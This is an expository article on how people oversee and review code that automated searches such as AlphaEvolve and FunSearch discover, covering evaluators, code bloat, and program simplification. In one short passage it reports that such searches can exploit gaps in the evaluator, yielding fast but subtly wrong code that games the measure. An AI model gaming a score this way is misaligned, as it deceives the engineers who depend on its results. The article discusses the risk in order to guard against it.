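# Oversight of machine-discovered code in critical infrastructure

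## What machine-discovered code is and where it is used

Machine-discovered code is source code, machine code or a circuit description that an automated search selected because it scored well, rather than something a person wrote to a design. People supply a working program to start from and a way of measuring improvement. The search then tries hundreds to millions of variations and keeps those with the best scores. Engineers have used the results in compilers, data centres, databases and computer chips, where the same few lines run so often that even a small saving is worthwhile.

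As with any software, whoever is responsible for machine-discovered code has to judge whether it does its job and step in when it stops doing so. With ordinary code, that person can ask the programmer or read the design document, but a search leaves behind only a program, a score and perhaps a language model's remarks on each change. Whether people can understand the program, and what grounds they might have for trusting it if they can't, depends a good deal on how the search selected it.

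### The search loop

AlphaEvolve, a system from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is an evolutionary coding agent, a search in which a language model writes the variations. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) sets out the system's loop in six lines of pseudocode and illustrates it with a program that learns to classify images.

The user starts with a complete program, which may be crude, and puts comment lines before and after each part that the search may change. AlphaEvolve rewrites only the code between these markers, as Google explains to new users, and leaves the rest unchanged. The user also writes an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and returns a score. The search keeps or drops the candidate based on that score. For a delivery planner, the evaluator might simulate a day's routes and return the total distance as a negative number, so that shorter routes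 score higher.

In each round, the system draws a parent program and a few others for inspiration from a database of earlier programs, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. In the published illustration, the parent is a small image classifier with an average score of 0.624, and the prompt also includes an earlier program that scored 0.513. The language model then generates a change to the parent as search-and-replace blocks. In the illustration, the change increases the number of processing blocks from three to six and uses a different training method. The system applies the change to the parent, the evaluator runs the resulting child program, and the system adds the child to the database with its score.

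Selection happens at the draw. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, has a fully published rule for it. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, group programs that have identical scores on every test input, and then pick group *i* with probability

P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the group's score and T a "temperature" that sets how strongly the search favours high scores. A group that scores T points above another is about 2.7 times as likely to supply the next parent. Within a group, shorter programs have better odds. FunSearch also runs several separate populations, or islands, so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. Every four hours it discards all programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those from the best program of a surviving island.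 Score and length are the only properties of a program that enter into any of this.

FunSearch drew about a million samples from its language model for its published results. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* suggests starting with a budget of about 100 programs. That is still far more code than anyone will read. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks.

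### Searched code and requested code

Many programmers now ask a language model for a function, read the result, and accept or reject it. In a search, the same model may write every variation, but an evaluator determines which ones are kept and so shapes the finished program. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* says that AlphaEvolve requires a program to compute the score for every candidate, so it cannot search for a quality that a person has to judge by hand.

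People therefore exercise judgement before the search, when they write the evaluator, and after it, when they review the winning code. Dmitrii Batkovich of the software company JetBrains, quoted by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, describes the same division of labour, with engineers keeping control of the benchmark, the review and the release decision. *EvoMaestro* (2026) reports that existing systems run mostly as automated pipelines and give experts few ways to steer during a search, and it presents a tool meant to change that.

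The results then depend heavily on the evaluator, which the customer has to build. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists what Google supplies (the language models, the program database, and the component that writes the prompts) and leaves the evaluator to the user, who knows the business. The product's guidance differs on how to score incorrect programs. The scoring guide says a wrong program should get a failing score however fast it runs, and Google Cloud calls this the primary defence against programs that game the measure. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so that a program which passes four tests out of five gets 0.8, because near misses can guide the search towards better programs. An engineer can follow both by giving partial credit during the search and requiring the winning program to be correct,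 but has to think of combining them.

Any property the evaluator does not measure is at best left to chance. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* warns that the search will exploit such gaps, for instance with fast code that is subtly wrong in ways the tests miss. The evaluator measures readability only if a team asks for it. Novikov and colleagues let users add a grade for simplicity, which a separate language model assigns.

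The line between searched and requested code is somewhat blurred. A coding assistant that rewrites a function twenty times until the tests pass is running a small search, with the tests as its evaluator. The important differences are how many candidates were compared by score and how much of the choice a person made.

### Heuristics, kernels and held-out tests

Much of the machine-discovered code in production is either a heuristic or a kernel. A heuristic is a rule that makes a good but not provably best decision quickly, such as "put each parcel in the fullest van that still has room for it". A kernel, in the sense that matters here, is a small program that performs one numerical operation on a GPU or similar chip, such as multiplying two matrices. (The core of an operating system goes by the same name and is something else.)

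Before they use machine-discovered code, careful engineers run a held-out test, whose results the search never receives. For example, Novikov and colleagues collected the matrix sizes that users of a kernel needed, ran the search on half of them, and measured the result on the other half.

FunSearch's work on bin packing shows what such a test can establish. The task is to pack items into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. The parcel rule above is a standard heuristic for this, called "best fit". Romera-Paredes and colleagues started the search from best fit, scored candidates on artificial lists of items, and only afterwards tried the winner on four public test sets. On the set with the shortest lists, best fit used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the discovered rule used 5.30% more. On the set with the longest lists, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%.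 So the rule's advantage carried over to lists outside its own evaluator, and grew on lists longer than any the search had used. But if held-out cases come from the same source as the rest, they have the same gaps, and the test can't reveal them.

### From superoptimizers to AlphaEvolve

Automated search for programs is about forty years old. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a tool that tried every sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until one matched a target function. For the sign function, which returns −1, 0 or 1, it found a four-instruction program with no conditional jumps, while clever programmers needed six instructions. Massalin described the program's logic as convoluted, but a paragraph was enough to explain it. The tool tested candidates on a few chosen numbers and then on every integer from −1,024 to 1,024, a tiny fraction of the four billion possible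 inputs. Massalin then read the programs that passed, which was easy because they were only four to thirteen instructions long.

Five years later, Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, used a similar search to find jump-free instruction sequences for an IBM processor and built them into GCC, a widely used production compiler. Many of the sequences were new to the processor's architects.

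In 1992, John Koza's book *Genetic Programming* set out a different method. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), which describes a current search system, still lists the book as its first reference. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, changes them at random, swaps parts between them, and breeds from those that score best. It can handle longer programs than exhaustive search, though the programs tend to accumulate code that does nothing. Someone also has to design the random changes by hand for each kind of problem. In 2023, FunSearch removed the need for this by having a language model, which has learned the habits of human programmers, propose the changes.

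*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system trained by trial and error to write machine code one instruction at a time, with rewards for correct output and for speed. The researchers translated its routines for sorting three, four and five items into C++ and submitted them for review, and the maintainers of LLVM's standard C++ library accepted them. The researchers estimate that computers call these routines trillions of times a day.

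AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It works on whole files in any language and up to hundreds of lines of code, whereas FunSearch evolved a single Python function of ten to twenty lines. Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Any company with an account and an evaluator can now produce machine-discovered code, and the programs are much longer than the ones Massalin could check at a glance.

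### Three levels of understanding

Knowing what a piece of code computes, knowing why it works, and knowing where it fails are separate things, and AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers shows how much they can differ.

The last part of the routine puts three values, A, B and C, in order. The standard version fills the first place with min(A, B, C). AlphaDev's version uses min(A, B), which saves one instruction. Both versions fill the second place with max(min(A, C), B) and the third with max(A, C). A reader can confirm that the complete routine sorts correctly by running it on all six orderings of three different numbers.

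The routine can fill the first place correctly without looking at C because an earlier step has already compared B and C and swapped them if necessary. B is therefore never larger than C, so the smaller of A and B must be the smallest of the three.

Suppose a programmer copies the last part into another routine, where nothing has put B and C in order. With A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, the copied code returns 2, 3, 2, losing the 1 and repeating the 2 without an error message. The standard version would have returned 1, 3, 2, which is out of order but complete. To foresee this error, a reader has to know that the code relies on B ≤ C and whether every program that uses it meets that condition.

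For the sorting routine, knowing why the code works also shows where it fails. This is less true of heuristics. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that their packing rule beats best fit because it puts an item into a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill. That is a good explanation, but it doesn't tell an operator which mix of item sizes would make the rule do worse than best fit.

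The same researchers report that discovered programs tend to be easy to interpret. In one case, they read a program and found a symmetry in the problem that they had not known about, which they then used to improve the result. But they are comparing the programs with bare solutions, one of which is a list of more than 200,000 vectors, and almost any short program is readable compared with that. It is harder to say how readable discovered code is compared with code that a competent colleague would have written.

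### Critical infrastructure and the present uses

The US Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital to the country that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Any technology can qualify if its failure would do that much damage. The US government counts information technology among the critical sectors, alongside energy, water, transport, health care and finance, so a large data centre can qualify, just as a power station can.

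The documented deployments are mostly in data centres, databases, chips and AI training. Google's deployments include a rule that assigns jobs to machines, storage rules in its Spanner database, a circuit in its AI chips and a kernel that helps train its Gemini models. Klarna, a financial company, used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of a machine-learning model, not to move money. InfoQ notes that the performance figures in the July 2026 announcement all come from Google or its customers. Other sectors may depend on machine-discovered code without having run a search for it themselves, since software for a hospital or a waterworks can call the same C++ sorting library as any other program.

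Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May of that year, describes work on AC optimal power flow. This calculation determines how much each generator on a power grid should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping voltages and line loads within limits. Exact methods are slow, so researchers train neural networks to propose answers. AlphaEvolve helped improve one such network, raising the share of feasible answers, those that respect all the limits, from 14% to over 88%. Google DeepMind presents the gain as a reduction in the heavy processing needed to repair the other answers. Up to 12% of answers still need that repair, and a feasible answer is not necessarily the cheapest. The result concerns a model for a grid calculation, and the report does not describe machine-discovered code controlling a running grid.

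## Why evolved programs gather code that does nothing

Anyone who reads an evolved program has to find out which parts affect what it does. In genetic programming, most parts often have no effect. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, recall that early researchers were baffled to find that much of the code played no part in what the programs did, and that in long runs this was true of nearly all of it. The problem is usually called bloat, meaning growth in program size without a matching gain in score. Programs also grow for good reason. Silva (2008) describes code growth as a healthy result of the search for better solutions, and bloat is the growth beyond that.

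Researchers have proposed several causes. Some depend on how genetic programming makes random changes, while others need little more than selection by score. The difference matters for newer systems such as AlphaEvolve, which select by score but have a language model write the changes.

### Kinds of intron

Genetic programmers call a piece of inert code an intron, after similar redundant stretches in DNA. In the expression 0 × (x + 7), the part in brackets is an intron, because the product is zero for every x. In "if 2 < 1 then A else B", A is an intron because the program never runs it. The double negation in "not (not x)" is also an intron, because removing it leaves the value unchanged.

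Some introns tolerate changes and others don't. A random change can replace A or x + 7 with almost anything without affecting the output, whereas deleting one "not" from the double negation reverses the answer. Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, use the term "absolute intron" for code that has no effect and can be randomly changed without harm.

They also distinguish global introns, which have no effect for any valid input, from local introns, which have no effect for the inputs tried but can have one for others. Suppose the task is to square a number, and the evaluator tries 0, 1, 2 and 3. The program "if x < 4 then x × x else 0 + 0" passes all four tests, as plain x × x would. The condition and the "else" branch don't affect the result in those tests, but they make the program return 0 for every larger number.

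Local introns are a greater worry than global ones for anyone who has to approve the code, because they can make the program fail in use, and a reviewer who has seen only the test results has no reason to suspect them. Global introns waste the reader's time and perhaps some computing time.

### Hitchhiking and protection

Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree. Each node is an operation, a variable or a number, and each branch is a smaller expression. In standard crossover, the search makes a child by replacing a random branch of one parent with a random branch from another. Most theories of bloat are about how crossover changes programs over many generations.

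The simplest explanation is hitchhiking, in which selection copies a useless piece of code because it sits next to a useful one. Walter Tackett showed in 1994 that this happens in genetic programming. According to Banzhaf and Bakurov, he also found that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection and did not bloat when the search ignored the scores. Both findings link bloat to selection, but they don't single out hitchhiking, since the rival explanations need selection too. It is also unclear why hitchhiking alone would make programs keep growing, since a random cut can remove useless code as easily as a random insertion can add it.

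A second explanation is that inert code protects working code. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) traces the idea to the programmer Andrew Singleton. Crossover cuts programs at random places, and a cut in working code usually does damage. The more inert code a program contains, the more likely the cut is to fall there instead. The program's children then tend to keep its score, so programs with a lot of inert code leave more intact copies.

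Nordin and Banzhaf put this into a formula for "effective fitness", the score that determines how fast a program really spreads once the damage from crossover is taken off:

f_eff = f × (1 − p_c × p_d × C_eff / C_abs)

Here f is the program's score, p_c is the probability that a selected program undergoes crossover, and p_d is the probability that a cut in working code makes the program worse. C_eff is the size of the working code and C_abs is the size of the whole program, so C_eff/C_abs is the probability that a random cut lands in working code.

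If the crossover probability is 0.9 and a cut in working code has a 0.8 chance of doing harm, a program with 10 working nodes and no inert ones keeps 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.28 of its score. If it gains 90 inert nodes, only a tenth of the cuts hit working code, and it keeps 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928. The longer program does the same job but spreads 3.3 times as fast. Another 900 inert nodes would raise the fraction kept only to 0.993, so further padding soon helps little.

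Under the same formula, programs that have reached a size limit and can't add more padding can spread faster by replacing working code with inert code, even if their scores fall. Suppose the limit is 100 nodes, and one program has 40 working nodes and a score of 1. Its effective fitness is 0.712. Another has lost half of that working code, filled the space with inert nodes, and scores 0.9. Its effective fitness is 0.770, so the second program spreads faster. Nordin and Banzhaf consider this effect undesirable in most cases. The lost code could well be a branch that added little to the score because it handled an uncommon input, but that an operator would have wanted to keep.

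To see whether real runs behave this way, Nordin and Banzhaf evolved programs to reproduce a polynomial from ten examples, with a population of 2,000. They replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, and counted the original as an intron if all ten outputs stayed the same. After the early generations, total length grew exponentially while the working part stayed short and the average score kept improving. As the share of inert code rose, fewer crossovers did damage. This fits the protection theory, but any process that added inert code would also have made damaging crossovers rarer, so the experiment doesn't establish that protection caused the growth.

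### Removal bias, drift and crossover bias

The removal bias explanation starts from an asymmetry in crossover. If a program contains an inert branch of six nodes, crossover can remove at most six nodes there without touching working code, but it can insert a branch of any size, perhaps fifty nodes, and the program will still work. Children that keep their parent's score therefore gain more nodes than they lose, on average. If this explanation is right, the harm from a crossover should depend strongly on the size of the branch it removes and much less on the size of the one it inserts.

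In 1998, William Langdon and Riccardo Poli proposed a more general cause, which researchers often call drift. Late in a run, improvements are rare, and selection mostly keeps programs that score the same as their parents. The search then wanders among different ways of writing the best program so far, and many more of these are long than short.

With the symbols x, 0 and 1 and the operations +, − and ×, only one single-node program returns x. Five three-node programs do, such as x + 0 and 1 × x, and so do 67 five-node programs. A search that picks at random among programs that return x will therefore tend to pick a long one, even though length has no advantage.

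In 2002, Terence Soule and Robert Heckendorn tested protection, removal bias and drift as explanations for growth. To test protection, they added mutations that change a single node. These mutations damage programs without lengthening them, so they shouldn't cause growth directly, but they do make padding more valuable. Programs grew more with these mutations, which is strong evidence for protection.

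They then compared the sizes of the branches that crossover removed and inserted with the change in score. Larger removals were associated with worse results, and the relation was much weaker for insertions, as one would expect from removal bias. Soule and Heckendorn also read this as evidence against drift, which seems less secure. The correlation shows that the asymmetry is real, but the surplus of long programs could still add to the growth.

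Crossover bias, which Stephen Dignum and Poli described in 2007, concerns the spread of program sizes rather than inert code. Random crossover leaves the average size of a population unchanged, because what one program loses another gains. But it produces many very short programs and a few very long ones. Suppose crossover turns five 20-node programs into programs of 2, 5, 8, 25 and 60 nodes, which still average 20. If the programs of 2 and 5 nodes are too short to do the job, selection removes them, and the other three average 31. The next round of crossover spreads the sizes out again.

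Banzhaf and Bakurov report that Dignum and Poli's model of the size distribution agreed with experiments. The model also implies that bloat should be worse if crossover has time to spread the sizes out before selection begins. It explains why programs get longer but not what the extra nodes contain, so one of the other theories has to explain why so much of the added code does nothing.

These causes can operate together, and selection is the only element they share. Selection weakened in Langdon and Banzhaf's very long runs, where the task was to approximate the short formula x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. In eleven runs with a population of 48 and no effective size limit, some lasting a million generations, the largest trees reached nearly 400 million nodes. Seven of the runs ended because the computer ran out of memory.

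In all but one run, though, trees repeatedly grew beyond 64 million nodes and then collapsed. In many generations of huge trees, every tree had the same score, and without differences in score, sizes could go up or down. This also fits the effective-fitness formula, since a program that is nearly all padding has almost nothing to gain from more. Few practical searches will get that far, so bloat is unlikely to stop by itself before the program is much too long to read.

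### The size-evolution equation and parsimony pressure

It is possible to predict how fast programs will grow without deciding which theory is right. If crossover leaves the average size unchanged, as random branch swapping does, then the average can change only because selection prefers some sizes to others. Poli and a colleague expressed this as a size-evolution equation:

E[μ(t+1) − μ(t)] = Σ_ℓ ℓ × (p(ℓ, t) − Φ(ℓ, t))

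Here μ(t) is the average program size in generation t, Φ(ℓ, t) is the share of programs of size ℓ, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability of selecting one. The average grows only if selection picks long programs more often than their share of the population, or short ones less often.

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, rewrote the equation to show its connection with Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology about how selection changes the average of any trait. If a program's chance of selection is proportional to its score, the expected growth becomes

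E[μ(t+1) − μ(t)] = Cov(ℓ, f) / f̄

where f̄ is the average score and Cov(ℓ, f) is the covariance of size and score, which is positive when longer programs tend to score higher.

An engineer who wants to stop the growth can therefore subtract a penalty proportional to each program's length from its score, so that selection uses f − cℓ instead of f. This is called parsimony pressure, and c is hard to choose. Programs still bloat if c is too small, but if it is too large, selection depends mostly on size rather than the task, and the search produces tiny, useless programs. When Nordin and Banzhaf tried a moderate constant penalty, it removed the introns completely, but the search no longer found the best solution.

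Poli and McPhee calculate c afresh in every generation. The covariance of size with the penalised score is Cov(ℓ, f) − c × Var(ℓ), where Var(ℓ) is the variance of the sizes. It is zero, and the expected average size stays the same, if

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

Suppose four programs have sizes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 nodes and scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8. The average size is 25, the average score is 6, the covariance of size and score is 17.5, and the variance of size is 125. Without a penalty, the average size should rise by 17.5 / 6, or about 2.9 nodes, in one generation. The formula gives c = 17.5 / 125 = 0.14, and subtracting 0.14 per node changes the scores to 2.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 2.4. Selecting programs in proportion to these scores keeps the expected average size at exactly 25.

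In the example, the penalty also drops the program with the best original score, 8, to third place, behind a 10-node program that scored half as much. Because the penalty applies to every node, whether or not it does anything, the search can lose useful long programs along with padded ones. Engineers should therefore still use the original score to choose the final winner.

In Poli and McPhee's experiments, the method kept average program size under tight control, and they could even let it rise during some phases of a run and force it down in others. An engineer could use this to allow growth while the search is still producing new approaches, then shrink the programs before anyone has to read them. Nordin and Banzhaf had already suggested something similar, with a penalty that increases towards the end of the run. But even when the average is steady, the winning program may be much longer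 than average, or may be short and still contain a local intron.

### Size limits, operator equalisation and multi-objective selection

A fixed size limit is easier to set up, and it guarantees that the winning program stays within the limit. But it is hard to know how long a good solution has to be. A common rule of thumb is to estimate the length of the shortest possible solution and add 50% to 200%. Nordin and Banzhaf warn that some searches need inert code many times the size of the working code before they find an exact solution, so a limit that suits the finished program may be too tight for the search.

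Size limits can also make programs longer if engineers implement them carelessly. When a child exceeds the limit, many systems keep an unchanged copy of its parent instead. Parents near the limit produce oversized children most often, so they are also copied this way most often, and the population fills up with programs near the limit. Giving the oversized child a score of zero avoids this.

Operator equalisation, which grew out of the crossover-bias theory, controls the whole distribution of program sizes. It sets a target number of programs for each size range and rejects most children whose range is already full. This stops crossover from filling the population with tiny programs and keeps runs essentially free of bloat. However, the search discards many of the children it produces, which wastes a lot of time when each one takes minutes to score.

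With multi-objective selection, nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for each node. The search treats score and size as separate goals and discards a program only if another is at least as good on both and better on one. The remaining programs range from short and crude to long and accurate. A reviewer can then judge whether the last half per cent of performance is worth another forty lines, a choice that a single penalised score would hide. However, a one-node program survives unless another one-node program scores higher, so useless tiny programs can take up a good part of the population.

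### When a language model writes the changes

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a language model's edits instead of random branch swaps. Removal bias and crossover bias both depend on random cuts, so neither should operate here in its original form. This is an inference from how the theories work, and no experiment has shown it.

Protection should be much weaker too, since a model's edits aren't placed at random, and extra code does little to divert them from the parts that matter. Protection might persist in another form. When a model writes a faulty change, a program with a fallback for errors may keep a reasonable score, whereas a leaner program would crash. Selection could then favour layers of defensive code that no one asked for, though this too is conjecture.

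Hitchhiking should carry over almost unchanged. The evaluator scores a whole edit, so if a model adds one helpful line and four useless ones, all five stay. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that edits typically combine several kinds of change. This gives useless lines many chances to be kept along with helpful ones.

The answer is less clear for drift. Long programs with any given behaviour still far outnumber short ones, and selection based only on the score still favours neither. But the argument also assumes that the search picks among them more or less at random, and language models don't. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had a model change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, whatever its effect. They repeated this with 50 differently worded instructions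 and three starting programs. The typical series went through only about 10 different program structures, compared with about 143 for random changes to branches.

So a model tends to return to a few familiar forms instead of spreading across the many longer equivalent programs, which should weaken drift. The size of this effect depends on the instruction and the model. When the researchers asked for "exploratory modifications", the series averaged 140 structures, about as many as with random changes, and the most varied model produced up to 225. Gurkan and colleagues counted distinct programs and structures but did not track whether programs became longer, and they worked in a very small language for moving an agent around a grid. Their results therefore bear on one assumption of the drift theory but don't test bloat itself.

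FunSearch prefers the shorter of equally good programs. This works against the drift toward longer code, which happens because equally good programs are more often long than short. AlphaEvolve's grade for simplicity could have a similar effect if the user turns it on.

Programs edited by a language model may also grow for a reason that doesn't apply to random crossover. The full form of Price's theorem has a second term for the average change in length between parent and child. Random branch swapping makes this term zero, but a language model's edits may tend to add or remove code. If they add two lines on average, programs will get longer by about two lines per generation even when longer programs don't score better. Poli and McPhee's penalty cancels only the effect of selection, so it wouldn't prevent this growth.

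Pelleriti and colleagues measured median growth of a third on mathematical tasks and none on programming-contest tasks that began with long programs. Their measurements don't show how much of the growth comes from the model's edits and how much from selection. A team could separate the two using its own search log, by comparing each child's length with its parent's and the length of selected programs with the average. If most of the growth comes from the model's edits, the team can ask for shorter edits in the prompt, but if it comes from selection, the team has to change the score.

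## Experiments on simplifying evolved programs

An engineer can remove inert code from the winning program after the search finishes, whatever caused the bloat. Genetic programmers call this simplification. They first used it to make evolved programs readable, and later also ran it during searches to keep programs small. Deleting code is easy to automate, but establishing that the shorter program still does the same job is harder, because most simplifiers compare the two versions only on the available inputs.

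### Deleting code at random

Spector and Helmuth (2014), in *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber*, simplify programs written in Push, a language designed for evolved programs. Push has essentially one grammar rule, that brackets must balance, so a simplifier can delete almost any piece and the program will still run.

The simplifier takes a program, a set of tests and a number of steps. In 80% of the steps it deletes one or two randomly chosen items, where an item is an instruction, a constant or a whole bracketed block. In the other 20% it picks an item and removes the brackets inside it. It then runs the new version on the tests. If every test score matches the original program's, the simplifier continues from the new version. Otherwise it returns to the previous one. Computer scientists call this hill climbing.

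Spector and Helmuth tested simplification by hill climbing on programs for four tasks, including multiplying two three-bit numbers and counting words. They simplified each program 100 times, using 10,000 steps each time. The programs reliably became shorter, though the same program could end up at different lengths in different runs. A hill climber can get stuck when two pieces must be removed together. For instance, it can shorten the double negation "not (not x)" only in a step that happens to delete both "nots".

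How much passing the tests guarantees depends on the task. There are only 64 pairs of three-bit numbers, so a shortened program that passes tests on all of them is certain to match the original. Tests of a word-counting program can't cover every possible text, so a shortened version that passes them may still differ from the original on other texts.

### Results on unseen tests

Simplified programs sometimes work better than the originals. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) had noticed this in earlier experiments, and in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* they measured how often it happens. They used about 900 evolved programs for 24 introductory programming tasks, such as replacing spaces with line breaks. Every program had passed all its training cases, the tests that the search used for scoring. Five versions of the simplifier then shortened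 each program 100 times, and the researchers ran the shortened programs on tests that neither the search nor the simplifier had used.

Most programs shrank to half their length or less, and the share that passed all the unseen tests rose from 65% to 76%. Of the 156,404 simplifications of programs that had failed an unseen test, 53,787 (34%) passed them all, while 3,735 (1.3%) of the 293,000 simplifications of programs that had passed now failed. Simplification took a modest amount of computation, since 10,000 steps need as many test runs as ten generations of a search with 1,000 programs.

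Helmuth and colleagues suggest that large evolved programs contain ad hoc pieces that fit particular training cases, and that deleting these pieces leaves a program closer to a general solution. Most of the repaired programs were short after simplification, with fewer than about 25 items. But difficult tasks tend to need longer programs and are also harder to get right, so length may partly reflect task difficulty.

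Simplification lowered the overall pass rate on only one task, Double Letters. It did not harm five of the task's six evolved programs. The sixth had passed the unseen tests, but only 37 of 100 runs of the original simplifier produced a shortened version that still did. That program can account for at most 500 of the 3,735 failures. The others came from tasks on which repairs made up for them, so a team that looked only at the pass rate for each task would have missed them.

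Helmuth and colleagues recommend that Push users always simplify their final programs. This is sensible on average, but an operator has one particular program and needs to know whether it is among the 1.3%. Testing the simplified program on fresh held-out data can help, but if the team uses those data to pick the best of a hundred shortened versions, the test has become part of the search.

### A branch that no test reaches

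Suppose a search has evolved a rule for placing jobs on two machines, A and B. The rule returns "wait" if neither machine has enough free memory for the job, and otherwise picks the machine with more free memory. In every test, at least one machine has enough free memory. A simplifier deletes the condition and the "wait" branch, and because every test answer stays the same, it keeps the shorter rule, "pick the machine with more free memory".

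| | Job needs | Free on A | Free on B | Full rule | Shortened rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 4 GB | 10 GB | 6 GB | A | A |
| Test 2 | 8 GB | 5 GB | 9 GB | B | B |
| Test 3 | 2 GB | 3 GB | 7 GB | B | B |
| In use | 12 GB | 10 GB | 6 GB | wait | A |

On a busy day, a 12 GB job arrives and the shortened rule sends it to a machine with 10 GB free. The job runs out of memory and may crash other jobs too. The deleted branch had no effect on the three tests, but it would have prevented this crash in real use. Calling a piece of code inert therefore means little unless one specifies the set of inputs.

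A simplifier treats the squaring program from earlier, "if x < 4 then x × x else 0 + 0", the same way, because its tests also leave one branch unused. Deleting that branch repairs the program, but nothing in the tests distinguishes this deletion from the harmful one, so the same method can repair some programs and break others.

In Helmuth and colleagues' experiment, repairs outnumbered breakages by about fourteen to one. That ratio probably depends on where the untested code comes from. In their programs it arose by accident, and such code is seldom right. Language models learn from code written by human programmers, who deliberately add branches for cases such as empty lists and full disks, so an operator is more likely to want to keep an untested branch in a model's code. If so, simplifying AlphaEvolve's programs in this way would be riskier than simplifying Push programs.

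Engineers can reduce the risk without working out expected outputs for more tests. They can run the original and simplified programs on recorded production inputs or random ones, and examine every difference in output. For some programs, an equivalence check can cover all allowed inputs. It also helps to have a person read any deleted code that the tests never ran, which is usually much less than the whole program.

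### Algebraic rules and numerical thresholds

Some simplifiers use algebra instead of tests. They replace A × 0 or A − A with 0, which is correct for any ordinary number. Kinzett, Johnston and Zhang, in *Numerical Simplification for Bloat Control and Analysis of Building Blocks*, list fourteen rules of this kind. One replaces A ÷ A with 1, which is wrong when A is zero unless the system defines 0 ÷ 0 as 1.

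To recognise A ÷ A when A is a long expression, the simplifier computes a short number, called a hash, from the numerator and another from the denominator, and treats the two expressions as equal if the hashes match. Different expressions can occasionally have the same hash, and the simplifier would then delete code that matters. Algebraic rules also miss many redundancies because they cover only the patterns that someone has listed.

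Kinzett and colleagues compare the rules with a numerical method, which records the smallest and largest value of each part of a program on the training data. In a sum, the simplifier deletes a term if its range is less than 0.001 times the sum's smallest absolute value. In their example, the term lies between 0.020 and 0.027 and the sum between −10.0 and −7.3. The term's range of 0.007 is just under the limit of 0.0073, so the simplifier deletes it. On the training data, this changes the sum by at most 0.027. But the term might depend on a measurement that happened to be steady during training, and if the term rose to 5 in use, the simplified program's sum would be off by 5.

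On one task, sorting images of coins into heads, tails and plain background, both methods made the programs about 40% smaller when Kinzett and colleagues applied them every fourth generation. The numerical method did slightly better on some other tasks.

Another approach is to mark the parts of a program that run during the tests and delete the rest. Researchers have classed this as exact simplification, meaning that the program's behaviour stays the same. But the method is exact only for the tests, and it would delete the "wait" branch from the job-placing rule.

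### Replacing subtrees that have the same outputs

Banzhaf and Bakurov's simplifier can find redundancies that no one has written a rule for. To score a tree, genetic programming has to compute the output of every subtree anyway, so the simplifier stores these outputs, one number for each row of training data. It then goes through the following steps:

1. Compare every pair of subtrees and list the pairs whose outputs match to five decimal places.
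2. Take the largest subtree on the list and put the smallest one with the same outputs in its place.
3. Cross the replaced subtree, and everything inside it, off the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

In the published example, the simplifier finds that 3 × X₁ on one branch has the same outputs as X₁ + X₁ + X₁ on another. It also replaces a large subtree with the variable X₀. That subtree contains 0 × 3 × X₁, which is always zero, but the simplifier does not need to simplify it separately because it starts with the largest subtrees.

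Banzhaf and Bakurov tested the method on five sets of real measurements with between 103 and 1,005 rows, on tasks such as predicting the strength of concrete. They ran each search 30 times with no limit on tree depth, and used 70% of the rows for training. The simplified trees were on average between a third and a half as long as the originals. The best programs had practically the same error after simplification, on both the training rows and the rest. Rounding caused small differences in about 1% of cases.

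Checking only the training rows worked well here, probably because the programs used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Two such formulas that agree to five decimal places on dozens of varied rows will usually agree everywhere, and a program without an "if" has no branches that the training rows could miss. The result is little evidence that the check would work for schedulers and cache policies, which contain many conditions. Even with a formula, the check can fail if, say, one measurement was zero in every training row.

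### The cost of approximate simplification

Banzhaf and Bakurov also let the simplifier swap subtrees whose outputs were close but not identical. At a setting of 10%, it treated two subtrees as equal if the difference between them was among the smallest 10% of differences between subtrees in the tree. They tried settings of 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and the trees became 10 to 20 times shorter than the originals.

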